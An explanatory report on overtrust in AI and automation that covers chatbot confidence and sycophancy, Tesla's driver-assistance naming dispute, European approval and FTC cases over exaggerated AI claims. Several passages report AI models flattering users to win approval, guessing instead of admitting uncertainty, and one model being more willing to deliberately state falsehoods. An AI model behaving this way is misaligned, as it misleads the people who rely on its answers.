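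Steyvers and colleagues then changed the wording of the explanations to reflect the model's confidence. People's estimates became more accurate, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models in the study are now old, but the result suggests that developers could reduce overtrust by passing on the information about confidence that their systems already contain.

Attaching the same warning to every answer may lower trust overall, but it can't help people decide which answers to trust less. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, ten of them wrong. With identical warnings, a user would have to check 80 answers at random to find eight of the errors on average. If the chatbot instead expresses doubt about only 20 answers, including eight of the wrong ones, the user can find those eight by checking those 20.

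General warnings have become rarer. Sonali Sharma and colleagues tested successive generations of models on medical questions and images, and found that medical disclaimers had largely disappeared from the answers between 2022 and 2025 (*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, 2025). They counted disclaimers, so their study can't show how many people would have acted on them. But someone worried about a symptom now gets fewer reminders that a chatbot isn't a doctor, while its answers sound more expert.

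In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) list confident phrasing, citations, neat structure and human-like conversation among the features that can lead people to rely too much on a language model. A researcher could measure overreliance by giving people a mix of right and wrong answers and counting how many wrong ones they accept. The researcher would also need to count the right answers they reject, because otherwise a group that rejected every answer would get a perfect score.

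Evidence from outside the laboratory is rougher. Ibrahim and colleagues used three language models to sort 1,339 reported AI incidents from 2015 to 2025, and counted a case as overreliance only when all three agreed. The number of such cases grew as people used AI more, but their share of the total stayed steady. The data cover every kind of AI system, but only incidents that somebody noticed and reported. In one well-known case, skilled lawyers submitted a court brief with six citations that a chatbot had invented, although they could have looked the cases up.

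### Commerce, difficulty or impatience

Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy, because sycophancy makes people more likely to adopt a chatbot and keep using it. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update supports the idea that approval ratings can make a product more sycophantic. The evidence that flattery is profitable is weaker. People in the experiments said they would return, but nobody tracked whether they did or whether they paid. A company that charges a flat monthly fee earns nothing extra from another hour of conversation and has to pay for the computing, but it does gain if flattered customers renew their subscriptions.

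Some of the problem is technical. When Kalai and colleagues told the models the exact penalty for a wrong answer, the models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the consistency check, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question. Years of training for accuracy may have caused this excessive guessing, in which case the technical problem is partly a result of the old incentives.

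Caution also costs money. The consistency check uses the model three times for each question, twice to produce answers and once to compare them. The right amount of caution also depends on what the user plans to do. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. Few people mention how much certainty they need, so a chatbot often can't distinguish these cases.

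Developers can fairly reply that users find hedging annoying. A guess with a 60% chance of being right is useful to someone who is brainstorming or can check the answer in seconds, and a model that withheld it would be worse for them. People who see a warning on every harmless question will also learn to ignore warnings. This may be a good reason to remove standard disclaimers, though much more so for questions about recipes than for questions about chest pain.

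Impatience with hedging can't explain the birthday example, however, because Kalai had asked for an answer only if the model knew it. The uncertainty was also detectable, since asking again produced a different date. More likely, developers had trained the model to do well on tests that reward guessing, and checking every answer would have cost more. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

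### Whether users reward caution

Models have become much better at abstaining. When VentureBeat reported on the earlier index, the lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience was 48%, and Gemini 3 Pro's was 88%. Later, when GPT-5.5 led the accuracy ranking, Artificial Analysis put the lowest rate at 17%. By autumn 2026, the lowest was Gemini 4 Argon's 4%. Artificial Analysis removed some of the easier questions in October 2026, so the 4% figure isn't strictly comparable with the others. A model could also get a rate of 0% by refusing every question, although Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 11% and the best overall score.

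A new model can be less cautious than its predecessor. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it has to answer from memory. It gives more right answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. A customer who noticed only the additional right answers would consider it an improvement. Mythos 5.1 is also more likely than other recent Claude models to deliberately state falsehoods when its instructions call for it and the harm seems low.

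These results show what developers have built, but not whether customers chose a model because it admitted uncertainty. The closest thing to a market test came in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5, which it had trained to be less sycophantic. Many users complained that the new model felt cold. Within days, OpenAI made GPT-4o available again to paying customers, and it soon made GPT-5 warmer. Users had other complaints too, such as losing a familiar product without warning, so they weren't simply demanding flattery. But their reaction gave other developers little reason to expect that users would welcome a less flattering model.

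Business customers may be more willing than consumers to pay for caution. Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, helped Artificial Analysis develop the latest version of a test of legal work. The test gives an AI agent no credit for a document that contains a material hallucination, even if the document meets every other requirement. A law firm that files an invented citation can expect a judge or opposing lawyer to find it. But someone who takes bad advice about a quarrel with a friend may never find out it was bad, and may go back to the same chatbot after the next quarrel.

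## Rules on what driver-assistance systems may be called

Regulators can either prove that a product's name misleads people after the product goes on sale, or make acceptable wording a condition of selling it. California took the first approach against Tesla and needed almost five years to get rid of the name "Autopilot". In Europe, where Tesla needs official approval for the system, the company gave up the name "Full Self-Driving" about six months after its first approval.

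### How California built its case

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses the companies that make and sell cars in the state, and can ask for a company's licence to be suspended or revoked if its advertising is untrue or misleading. California DMV's *Accusation* (2022), the formal charge against Tesla's dealer licence, lists claims that Tesla made on five dates between May 2021 and July 2022, mostly on its website.

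Tesla used the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and promised trips with no action by the driver, although no Tesla on sale could operate as an autonomous vehicle. It also described an entire journey in which the owner would get in and tell the car where to go, or say nothing and let the car check their calendar. At the destination, the owner would step out at the entrance, and the car would find a parking space and come back when summoned.

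The DMV argued that the two names were claims about the car as well as labels. Buyers don't take a name like "Mustang" literally, but "Full Self-Driving" describes something that a car could do and that buyers want. Tesla had published a disclaimer saying that the features needed active supervision and did not make the car autonomous. The DMV replied that the disclaimer did not correct the original claims because it contradicted them, which was itself misleading.

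The case then moved slowly, as the dates in the DMV's documents and in press reports show.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2021 | The DMV opens its investigation |
| July 2022 | It files its accusation |
| November 2023 | It sets out its charges again in a further filing |
| June 2024 | Judge Juliet Cox refuses to dismiss the case |
| July 21–25, 2025 | Cox holds a hearing |
| November 20, 2025 | Cox proposes a decision against Tesla |
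| December 16, 2025 | The DMV adopts her findings and reduces the penalty |
| February 13, 2026 | Tesla's lawyers date a complaint asking a court to overturn the decision |
| February 17, 2026 | The DMV announces that Tesla has complied |

Cox is an administrative law judge, who hears disputes between state agencies and the businesses they regulate. She could only propose a decision, which the California DMV then had to adopt, change or reject. The DMV accepted all her findings about the violations, according to its *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025).

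### What the judge made of the two names

Cox found the names misleading for different reasons. Electrek's *FSD false advertising case* quotes her describing "Full Self-Driving" as "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". Tesla had argued that no reasonable person would take the name to mean the car could fully drive itself.

Cox judged the name "Autopilot" by what a reasonable buyer would understand. She found that such a buyer could believe a car on Autopilot didn't need their constant, undivided attention, though she did not find the name unambiguously false. Tesla has long compared the system to an aircraft's autopilot, which does much of the flying but still needs a pilot. The comparison is partly fair, but most car buyers have never flown a plane. Cox placed the name in a "long but unlawful tradition" of using ambiguity to mislead consumers while keeping some deniability.

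At a June 2024 hearing reported by Claims Journal, Tesla's lawyers also argued that "capability" referred to the future, meaning that the cars would be able to drive themselves after software updates. Cox later rejected the same defence of the claim about trips with no action by the driver, because Tesla had written it in the present tense. Tesla had also suggested that only "legal reasons" prevented full autonomy, which could easily lead a buyer to conclude that the technology was finished and that supervision was a formality.

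### Why the DMV did not need a deceived customer

After the decision, Tesla complained that "not one single customer came forward to say there's a problem". *Tesla engaged in deceptive marketing for Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, judge rules* quotes Cox's earlier finding that the DMV doesn't need evidence that an advertisement actually deceived or harmed anyone before it can "act affirmatively to prevent deceptive advertising".

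A customer who sues for money generally has to show what they lost, whereas the DMV is trying to protect people who haven't seen the advertisement yet. If the DMV had to wait until someone was harmed, the first victim might be a pedestrian rather than a customer.

Complaints are also a poor measure of overtrust, because many drivers never encounter the rare error that would show them they trust the system too much. WardsAuto's *Tesla faces sales pause in California amid autonomous probe* reports that the DMV's evidence did include user complaints, along with Tesla's website, emails and social media posts. Tesla may have meant only that no customer testified.

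Cox also considered surveys of how people understood the marketing. According to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling*, a poll from Tesla's own expert found that the systems' names left roughly a third of buyers at least partly confused about what the systems could do. Some of those buyers may have had only a detail wrong, but Tesla commissioned the poll for its defence, so the result is unlikely to exaggerate the confusion.

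The lack of an identified victim limited what Cox could order. The DMV originally asked for restitution, if applicable, for people who had lost money. Cox decided against it because no measurable financial loss had been established and calculating one would have been impractical. A regulator can therefore stop a seller from using a misleading name without proving that it harmed anyone, but will find it much harder to make the seller repay what it earned by using the name.

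### Tesla's other objections

Tesla's most unusual defence was that the DMV had waited too long. *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (Los Angeles Times, 2023) reports that Tesla said the department had known about "Autopilot" since 2014 and "Full Self-Driving" since 2016, and that the company had relied on its "implicit approval". A business does have a reasonable interest in knowing the rules before it spends years building a brand. But an agency doesn't approve advertising by being slow to investigate it, and later buyers who were misled are no better off because earlier buyers were misled too.

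The free-speech objection is more serious. Tesla said California's rules restricted truthful, non-misleading speech, which the First Amendment protects. The Supreme Court held in *Central Hudson* (1980) that misleading advertising loses this protection, so the objection largely depends on whether Tesla's advertising was misleading, a question Cox had already answered.

Tesla's free-speech argument is stronger for "Autopilot", whose meaning is ambiguous, than for a name that is simply false. In a 1982 case about lawyers' advertisements, *In re R.M.J.*, the Supreme Court said that states may ban misleading advertising outright, but may not completely ban information that is only potentially misleading if the advertiser could present it without deceiving people. A state may therefore ban a false name, but Tesla could argue that California should have required a clear explanation of "Autopilot"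 instead of making it drop the word.

Tesla is asking the Superior Court in Los Angeles to throw out the DMV's decision. In its complaint, Tesla calls the decision "factually wrong" and "legally flawed", according to KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute* (2026). Tesla argues that the DMV never proved consumers were confused about whether the cars were safe without a human at the wheel. It also says it never advertised the systems as fully autonomous and that it repeatedly warned customers against misuse, according to Briefly's *Tesla Appeals California Autopilot Ruling on First Amendment Grounds*. In a statement reproduced in *Tesla sues Calif. DMV after agency called its autopilot deceptive marketing* (2026), the DMV replied that Tesla had agreed to stop the practice and was "challenging it anyway", and said it would defend the decision.

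Tesla may have reasons to sue even though it has already changed its marketing. Electrek suggests that the finding could help people who are suing Tesla over crashes, and that it undermines what the company tells investors about autonomy. Both explanations are plausible, and if they are right, the finding may matter more to Tesla than the penalty.

### A penalty that Tesla could avoid

Cox proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. Tesla called this "draconian". Its factory in Fremont builds around half a million cars a year, so a 30-day stoppage would have delayed or prevented the production of about 41,000. Cox thought such a threat was necessary because Tesla had given the DMV no other reason to expect it to change the Autopilot name.

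The DMV permanently shelved the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to act before it would suspend the dealer licence. TTNews' *California Set to Suspend Tesla Sales Over Autopilot* reported that the DMV's director, Steve Gordon, said the agency was asking Tesla to brand its vehicles properly "as they've done in other markets". Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed that neither suspension would take effect.

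The threat worked within two months, but it came after more than four years of investigation and argument. Tesla lost no sales days and paid no restitution in the case. The seller in the earlier example earned 10,000 more by exaggerating than by being honest. If that were the gain per year, a seller who kept going for as long as Tesla did after May 2021 would earn about 47,000 extra before having to stop. A company has little financial reason to correct its advertising early if it expects a chance to do so at the end of the case.

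There are good arguments for giving companies that chance. The department mainly wanted to change the marketing, and a suspension would have hurt factory workers and customers waiting for cars. Tesla also had legal costs, bad publicity and a finding that others may use against it. These are deterrents, but they are hard to predict, and a company with a popular product may decide to risk them.

Tesla had to drop "Autopilot", which Cox considered ambiguous, but kept "Full Self-Driving", which she considered plainly false, by adding "(Supervised)". KFI AM 640 reported that Tesla had introduced that label more than two years earlier but used it inconsistently. The DMV had argued in 2022 that a disclaimer contradicting a product's name couldn't stop the name from being misleading. It may have accepted "(Supervised)" because a qualification inside the name is harder to miss than one elsewhere on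 a website. But in the UK survey by Moss and colleagues, the extra word made no difference to the total share of people who misjudged how much attention the system needs.

Dropping the name "Autopilot" may even have led some customers to choose a system with a bolder name, because lane centring now comes only with Full Self-Driving (Supervised). That system is more capable, but its name misled about as many people in the UK survey as "Autopilot" did.

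### A law aimed at names

While the case was under way, California's legislature passed SB 1398, a law specifically about how companies describe partial automation. It took effect in January 2023 and covers systems that steer and control speed but still need a driver. A manufacturer or dealer may not name or market such a system in a way that would lead a reasonable person to believe it makes the car autonomous. A violation counts as misleading advertising, which brings it within the DMV's existing powers.

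SB 1398 states explicitly that a name can mislead, a point the DMV had to argue against Tesla. It also requires sellers to give buyers a separate notice of what the feature can and can't do when they deliver a new car with the feature or add it through a software update. Notice at the time of an update is useful because the update can change what a driver has to do long after the sale.

The law does less to speed up enforcement. The DMV still has to notice the name, bring a case and persuade a judge about what a reasonable person would think, and the seller can use the name in the meantime.

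In Germany, competitors and business associations can sue over misleading advertising without waiting for a regulator. One such association, the Wettbewerbszentrale, sued Tesla in Munich, and in July 2020 the court barred several of the company's claims about Autopilot and autonomous driving. The judgment was open to appeal. Letting associations sue helps because no single rival wants to pay for exposing a misleading claim, whereas an association can spread the cost among its members.

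### Europe's approval process

A carmaker needs an authority's approval before it can sell a new type of car or driving system in the European Union, which gives officials a chance to object to a name. California's authorities have no such chance before cars go on sale, because manufacturers in the United States certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards.

UN Regulation 171 covers systems that assist with steering and speed while the driver remains responsible. It prohibits manufacturers from misleading customers about a system's capabilities, limits or level of automation. It also requires the car to monitor whether the driver is paying attention, to give increasingly urgent warnings if the driver isn't, and to stop if the driver still doesn't respond.

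These rules did not at first keep the name "Full Self-Driving" out of Europe. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved the system in April 2026, when Tesla still called it FSD Supervised. Claims Journal reports that RDW described it as more restrictive than the American version and announced that "a vehicle with FSD Supervised is not self-driving".

Carscoops' *Tesla Drops ‘Full Self-Driving’ Name For ‘Assisted Driving’ In Europe* reports that seven more countries, including Belgium and Denmark, accepted the system over the following months. For the rest, Tesla could either persuade each government separately or win a vote among all 27 EU members, which Carscoops says requires 15 countries in favour. Under the EU's general voting rules, those countries must also have at least 65% of the bloc's population. Germany has nearly 19%, more than half of the share opponents would need to deny Tesla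 a majority.

Germany's transport ministry objected to Tesla's name "Full Self-Driving" even with the word "Supervised" added, and regulators elsewhere had similar concerns. In October 2026 Tesla switched to "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its websites and in its online owner's manuals in Europe, but kept the old name in the United States.

The financial effects of delay can explain the difference. In California, Tesla could keep selling the system under the disputed name while the case continued, so it benefited from delay. In Europe, it couldn't sell the system in countries that hadn't approved it. At the American price of $99 a month, every 100,000 customers it had to wait for would cost it almost $10 million a month in lost fees, much more than changing the name.

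The authorities may not have made the name a formal condition of approval. Several approved the system under the old name, and Tesla may have changed it just to remove an argument against approval. But the episode shows that a company can adopt a modest name quickly when a bold one hinders sales.

### What an approval authority can be talked into

An approval authority that concentrated on a system's name might approve a car that still drove badly. A company under pressure will offer the concessions that cost it least, and renaming a system costs less than changing its software.

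Regulators have also looked at how Tesla's FSD drives. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that the Dutch authority approved a lower cap on how far the software can exceed the speed limit. In a 50 km/h zone, the change reduces the maximum speed from 75 km/h to 55 km/h. Braking distance rises with the square of speed, so a car needs about 86% more distance to brake from 75 km/h than from 55 km/h. The lower cap protects pedestrians regardless of what the driver believes about the system.

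The European Commission wants further safety changes before Tesla's assisted-driving system can have EU-wide approval, according to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving*. A committee of member states may vote on the system on December 15, 2026, according to a *Q&A* (2026) from the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group. *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the committee had already discussed the system at two meetings without voting. France intends to vote in favour, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026).

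If Tesla wins the vote, it will have less to gain from pleasing regulators. They could still act against a new misleading claim, but, much like the DMV, they would be doing so with the product already on sale. An authority could keep more influence by making approval depend on continued honest marketing, as long as it was willing to withdraw approval from a system that many people were using.

The official name is also only part of what people hear about a system. European drivers can read American websites, watch videos made by American owners and follow Elon Musk's posts. A Dutch authority can't do much about a driver in Rotterdam who learned about the system under its old name.

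### Lists of forbidden words

Britain and China have tried to simplify the question by specifying words that sellers can't use. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates two marketing offences. One is using restricted terms, which ministers will list in regulations, to promote a vehicle that the government hasn't authorised as self-driving. The other is communicating in a way that is likely to confuse people about whether a vehicle can drive itself.

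The two offences complement each other. With a list, prosecutors don't have to prove that a word misleads people, and companies know in advance what to avoid. But companies can choose another word that gives the same impression. A rule that banned only "Autopilot", for example, wouldn't cover "Co-pilot", which also misled some people in the UK survey. The second offence could apply to such a name, but prosecutors would have to prove that it misleads people.

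In 2025 the British government consulted on which terms to restrict and said it planned to implement the act in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, British buyers don't have this protection yet.

China acted faster. In April 2025 its industry ministry told carmakers not to advertise driver assistance with terms such as "autonomous driving" and "smart driving". This was a few weeks after three people died in a Xiaomi SU7 whose driver-assistance system had been on shortly before the crash. The ministry decides which vehicle models may go on sale in China, so manufacturers have a strong reason to follow its instructions without waiting for a court case. Tesla had removed "FSD" from the Chinese name of its system in March 2025, while it was still defending "Full Self-Driving" in California.

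A ministry with that much power can correct a misleading term within weeks, but it can also ban an accurate one, and a company has less opportunity to object. In California's long hearing, the department at least had to explain why each name was misleading, and Tesla could challenge the evidence.

### A sleeping driver on Interstate 80

On October 13, 2026, eight months after the DMV announced that Tesla had complied, a Tesla hit a parked police car near Fairfield, California. KQED's *After Sleeping Tesla Driver Crashes Into Patrol Car, CHP Investigates* reports that California Highway Patrol officers had closed several lanes of Interstate 80 after an earlier fatal crash. Dashcam footage shows the Tesla speeding past flares and cones and into the back of the patrol car. Two officers standing behind the car ran out of the way. Two others inside it were seriously injured but left the hospital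 the next day.

The driver, a 22-year-old man from Sacramento, had minor injuries. Investigators said he was not intoxicated. He told officers he had been asleep and using Full Self-Driving.

His statement alone does not establish that the system was on. A driver who has hit a police car has a reason to blame the software, and he may not know what the car was doing while he slept. EconoTimes' *Tesla Driver Said He Was Asleep Before I-80 Crash Injured Two Officers* (2026) notes that reports differ on whether the feature was active. Data from the car could help resolve this, and could also show whether the car detected that he wasn't watching the road and tried to wake him.

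Even if the system was on, its name may not have contributed to the crash. The driver might have known he had to stay awake and dozed off anyway, as tired people do in ordinary cars.

Viviani (2026) reports in *Dashcam* that the Highway Patrol hopes the footage will warn drivers against taking dangerous chances with these systems. A warning like this may persuade some people not to set off when they are tired. Once a driver has fallen asleep, however, only a car that detects this and responds in time can protect them.

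### Whether the new names made driving safer

Evidence that renaming a system makes its drivers more attentive is hard to find. Czupi and Shi's computer-based test of descriptive names gives some reason to expect "Tesla Assisted Driving" to work better than the old name, but it can't show how people drive after years of hearing that their car can drive itself.

Researchers will not soon be able to tell from crash figures whether a new name reduces crashes. Suppose a new name reduced crashes by 10% and drivers covered the same distance before and after the change. Researchers would need about 1,500 crashes before the change and 1,350 after to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. When NHTSA opened an investigation into 2.88 million Teslas in October 2025, it had linked only 14 crashes to Full Self-Driving.

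Attention is easier to measure because every journey provides data. Tesla's cabin cameras could show how long drivers look away from the road and how quickly they respond to a warning. Because the company changed the name in Europe but not in the United States, researchers could compare how much attention changed in each place around October 2026. If attention improved only in Europe, the new name would be one possible explanation.

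The comparison would still be imperfect. Tesla lowered the speed margin in Europe soon after it changed the name, and European drivers had used the system for six months at most, so many were still learning how it behaved. The researchers could reduce these problems by following people who had the system before the name change and by separately analyzing the weeks before Tesla lowered the margin.

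California would be harder to study because Tesla changed its products and pricing at about the same time as the names, so the people using each system probably changed too. If drivers became more attentive, the cause could be the new names, the new software or the departure of drivers who didn't want to pay $99 a month.

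## Consumer-protection cases over AI claims

No special rules govern what sellers may call most AI products, so regulators rely on general consumer law. In the United States, that is mainly Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it and since 2024 has accused a series of companies of exaggerating what their AI could do.

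### What makes a claim deceptive

In its 1983 policy statement, the FTC set out a three-part test for deception. First, a company must have said, omitted or done something likely to mislead people. Second, those people must be acting reasonably in the circumstances. If the company is addressing a particular group, such as teachers, the FTC considers what a reasonable member of that group would think. Third, the statement, omission or practice must be material, meaning that it is likely to affect consumers' conduct or decisions about the product (FTC, 2016).

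Under the FTC's 1983 Policy Statement on Deception, a claim can be deceptive if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers, even if it doesn't mislead most of them. In a UK survey, 44% of people misjudged how much attention Tesla's Full Self-Driving needs, which would probably count as a significant minority.

The FTC also doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone, according to Sayyed (2026) in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*. Sayyed, who used to head the FTC's policy planning office and wrote the comment for the think tank TechFreedom, adds that a disclaimer buried in the terms of service can't correct a prominent claim.

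Companies must also have evidence for their factual claims before they publish them. Lawyers call this requirement substantiation, and the FTC calls the evidence a "reasonable basis". The FTC explains that a company that advertises "tests prove" must have those tests. If a claim doesn't mention a particular kind of evidence, the FTC considers factors such as the type of product, the harm a false claim would do, the cost of gathering evidence and how much evidence experts in the field consider enough. A company that claims its software can check drug doses without a pharmacist therefore needs much stronger evidence than one that claims its software can sort holiday photos by location.

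This rule helps against overtrust because it makes the seller check its claims. A customer who wanted to know how often a chatbot invents facts would have to try thousands of questions, whereas the developer has probably done so already. The FTC can also act against an unsupported claim without proving it false.

### Applying the test to "98 percent"

Workado sold an online tool for detecting AI-written text. It advertised the tool as "98 percent" accurate, and the FTC challenged the figure in April 2025.

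Workado's claim is easy to identify because the company stated a number. According to the FTC (2025), Workado said its tool achieved this accuracy on all types of text from AI programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. A blogger or editor could reasonably expect it to work on ordinary articles, especially since Workado said it had developed the tool with blog posts and Wikipedia entries. But the FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained to classify only academic writing effectively.

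The claim was also material, because accuracy is the main reason to buy a detector. The FTC's guide for advertisers lists performance among its examples of material claims.

In independent tests on general-purpose text, Workado's tool was right 53% of the time, compared with the 98% the company claimed. At 53% accuracy, an editor who checked 200 documents would expect 94 mistakes, compared with 4 at 98% accuracy and about 100 from a coin toss. Even an excellent score on academic essays wouldn't have supported Workado's claim, because the company made it about text in general.

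Under the final order of August 2025, Workado may not make claims about how well its detectors work unless it has reliable evidence when it makes them. It must also keep that evidence and email eligible customers about the settlement, but it didn't have to pay anything. The email won't reach others at risk, such as students or freelance writers whom customers may have wrongly accused of using AI.

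### A robot lawyer and a weapons scanner

The other main FTC cases over AI claims also ended in settlements, so no court decided whether the agency's allegations were true.

DoNotPay advertised its subscription chatbot as "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot's legal documents and advice were as good as a human lawyer's, and had not employed lawyers to check their quality. The lack of testing was enough to make the comparison unsubstantiated, so the FTC didn't have to show that any particular document was defective.

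The FTC alleged that two of DoNotPay's more specific claims were false or misleading. According to the FTC's letters to people who commented on the settlement, DoNotPay promised to check a small business's website for violations of federal and state law using only the customer's email address. It also claimed that a general subscription included certain features that, according to the FTC, it did not include.

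DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop claiming without evidence that it could replace a professional. According to the FTC, it also had to warn people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the limits of its legal features. The warning may be more useful than a share of the money to a customer who still relies on a contract the chatbot wrote, because a badly drafted clause can go unnoticed for years, until there is a dispute.

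Evolv sold AI-powered security scanners to thousands of schools. The FTC alleged that the company deceptively advertised them as able to detect all weapons and misleadingly claimed that they were more accurate and cost-effective than metal detectors. One scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that was later used to stab a student at a New York school in 2022.

A claim to detect "all" weapons needs especially strong evidence, because a single miss can disprove it. Evolv also claimed that its scanners ignored harmless belongings. That makes the first claim harder to meet, because a more sensitive scanner will generally catch more knives but also stop more pupils carrying laptops and water bottles.

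Evolv's case comes closest to the pattern in driver assistance. A school that believes a scanner catches every weapon may reduce its other checks, and the children, who had no part in that decision, bear the consequences. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (Holyoak, 2024) supported the settlement partly because it protected students as well as the schools that bought the scanners. Evolv paid no money but had to let some schools cancel their contracts, many of which ran for several years.

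### Software that was supposed to run itself

Air AI sold conversational AI to small businesses and entrepreneurs. It marketed the software as a replacement for human customer service staff and told clients they could earn tens of thousands of dollars within days, according to BABL AI's *FTC Sues Air AI for Deceptive Profit Claims*. In its August 2025 complaint, the FTC alleged that some customers lost up to $250,000 and that many ended up in debt.

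The FTC's settlement with Air AI Technologies, announced in March 2026, included an $18 million judgment. The FTC suspended most of it because the company and its operators couldn't pay, leaving $50,000 for them to pay for customers. That is less than 0.3% of the judgment and would cover a fifth of the largest individual losses. The payment was due within 60 days, and the suspension depends on the defendants' sworn financial statements being true, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Trade Commission filed stipulated order for injunction against Air AI Technologies* (2026).

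Courts often suspend judgments like this one because there's little point in demanding money that a defendant doesn't have. But a seller that expects to spend the money it makes before a regulator catches it then has little reason to fear even an $18 million judgment. The settlement also permanently bans Air AI and its owners from selling business opportunities, which may hurt them more than the payment.

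Growth Cave sold people a way to start online education businesses and said its "AI software", GrowthBox, would "automate nearly 100% of the process". According to DLA Piper (2026), the FTC alleged that users had to do tasks by hand, such as uploading advertising material. The FTC put consumers' losses from the whole operation at nearly $50 million. Under the settlement, Growth Cave's two chief executives had to give up assets worth millions of dollars, including a house, to compensate customers.

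The GrowthBox claim resembles autonowashing because it understated how much work people still had to do. But customers would have discovered much of this work as soon as they had to do it, whereas users may not notice that a system needs supervision. Most of the allegations against Growth Cave and Air AI also concerned promises of income, so the cases are weaker evidence of how regulators would treat a useful product whose developer overstated its reliability.

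### Cox Media Group's "Active Listening"

Cox Media Group and two smaller marketing firms sold local businesses a service called "Active Listening". According to the FTC, the firms said the service used AI to detect relevant conversations through people's smart devices and target ads at them, and that these people had agreed to this.

The service couldn't do anything the firms claimed it could. PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight* (2026) reports that the firms bought lists of email addresses from data brokers and resold them at a markup. The lists didn't match the areas that customers had paid to target.

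The FTC (2026) finalised the orders in August, and the three firms must pay a total of $930,000. The case is AI washing in its simplest form, because the advertised AI capability did not exist. The false claim may also have given the wider public a reason to believe that their phones were listening to them.

### Why the payments are small

| Company | Year settled | Payment | Other main consequence |
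|---|---|---|---|
| Evolv | 2024 | None | Some schools could cancel contracts |
| DoNotPay | 2025 | $193,000 | Had to warn past subscribers |
| Workado | 2025 | None | Had to email customers and keep evidence for its claims |
| Air AI | 2026 | $50,000 of an $18 million judgment | Banned from selling business opportunities |
| Growth Cave | 2026 | Assets worth millions of dollars | Executives banned from selling business opportunities and credit repair |
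| Cox Media Group and two partners | 2026 | $930,000 | Twenty years of FTC oversight |

Leaving out Growth Cave, whose assets still had to be sold, the payments add up to $1.173 million.

The FTC has limited power to demand money from companies. It generally can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5 of the FTC Act. Until 2021 it often went to federal court to recover customers' money, but in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* the Supreme Court ruled that the law the agency had been using did not allow this. The FTC can still seek money when a company breaks certain rules. It accused both Air AI and Growth Cave of breaking its rules on business opportunities, and Air AI of also breaking its rules on telemarketing, which helps explain why those cases involved the largest sums.

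A company faces much greater risks once it is under an FTC order. Each violation of a final administrative order can bring a civil penalty of up to $53,088 at the 2025 rate, and the total could rise quickly if a regulator counted every misleading advertisement or sale separately. These penalties should discourage Workado or DoNotPay from repeating their claims, but a company that has never been caught can exaggerate once and may keep most of what it earns.

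For a small company that depends on one product, bad publicity and legal costs could be worse than a fine.

### What the Rytr reversal changed

In September 2024 the FTC objected to a feature of Rytr's AI writing assistant that wrote customer reviews, because it could add specific details the user had never supplied. Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr* describes the case as part of Operation AI Comply, a group of actions against five companies. Rytr agreed to stop offering a review-writing service. The commissioners had approved the case by three votes to two, and Andrew Ferguson, who voted against it, became the FTC's chairman in January 2025.

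On December 22, 2025, the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*, the agency concluded that the facts in its own complaint didn't amount to a violation of Section 5, that the order brought consumers no benefit, and that it unduly burdened AI innovation. In its AI Action Plan, published that July, the Trump administration had told the agency to review past orders for such burdens.

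According to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025), the FTC objected to condemning a service "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner". This concern is reasonable, since people can also write fake reviews with a word processor. The counter-argument is that a tool that invents a customer's experience on request is much better suited to fraud than a word processor.

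The FTC's decision to set aside its Rytr order doesn't protect companies that make false claims about their own products. The complaint concerned what Rytr's customers might do with the tool, not what Rytr had told them about its accuracy. Wiggin and Dana's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr LLC Final Order* quotes the agency as saying it would still pursue those who "deceive consumers about the capabilities of their generative AI". The FTC has since settled with Growth Cave and Air AI and brought the Cox case.

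A developer can lead people to trust a chatbot too much by training it to sound certain, even without making any claims about its accuracy. An agency that is reluctant to blame a developer for how its product might be used may also be reluctant to act against a chatbot's confident tone.

### The 2026 proposal on altered outputs

Six months later, the FTC proposed treating some design choices as deceptive after all. Its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) concerns developers who deliberately steer a system's answers towards goals that users haven't chosen and don't know about.

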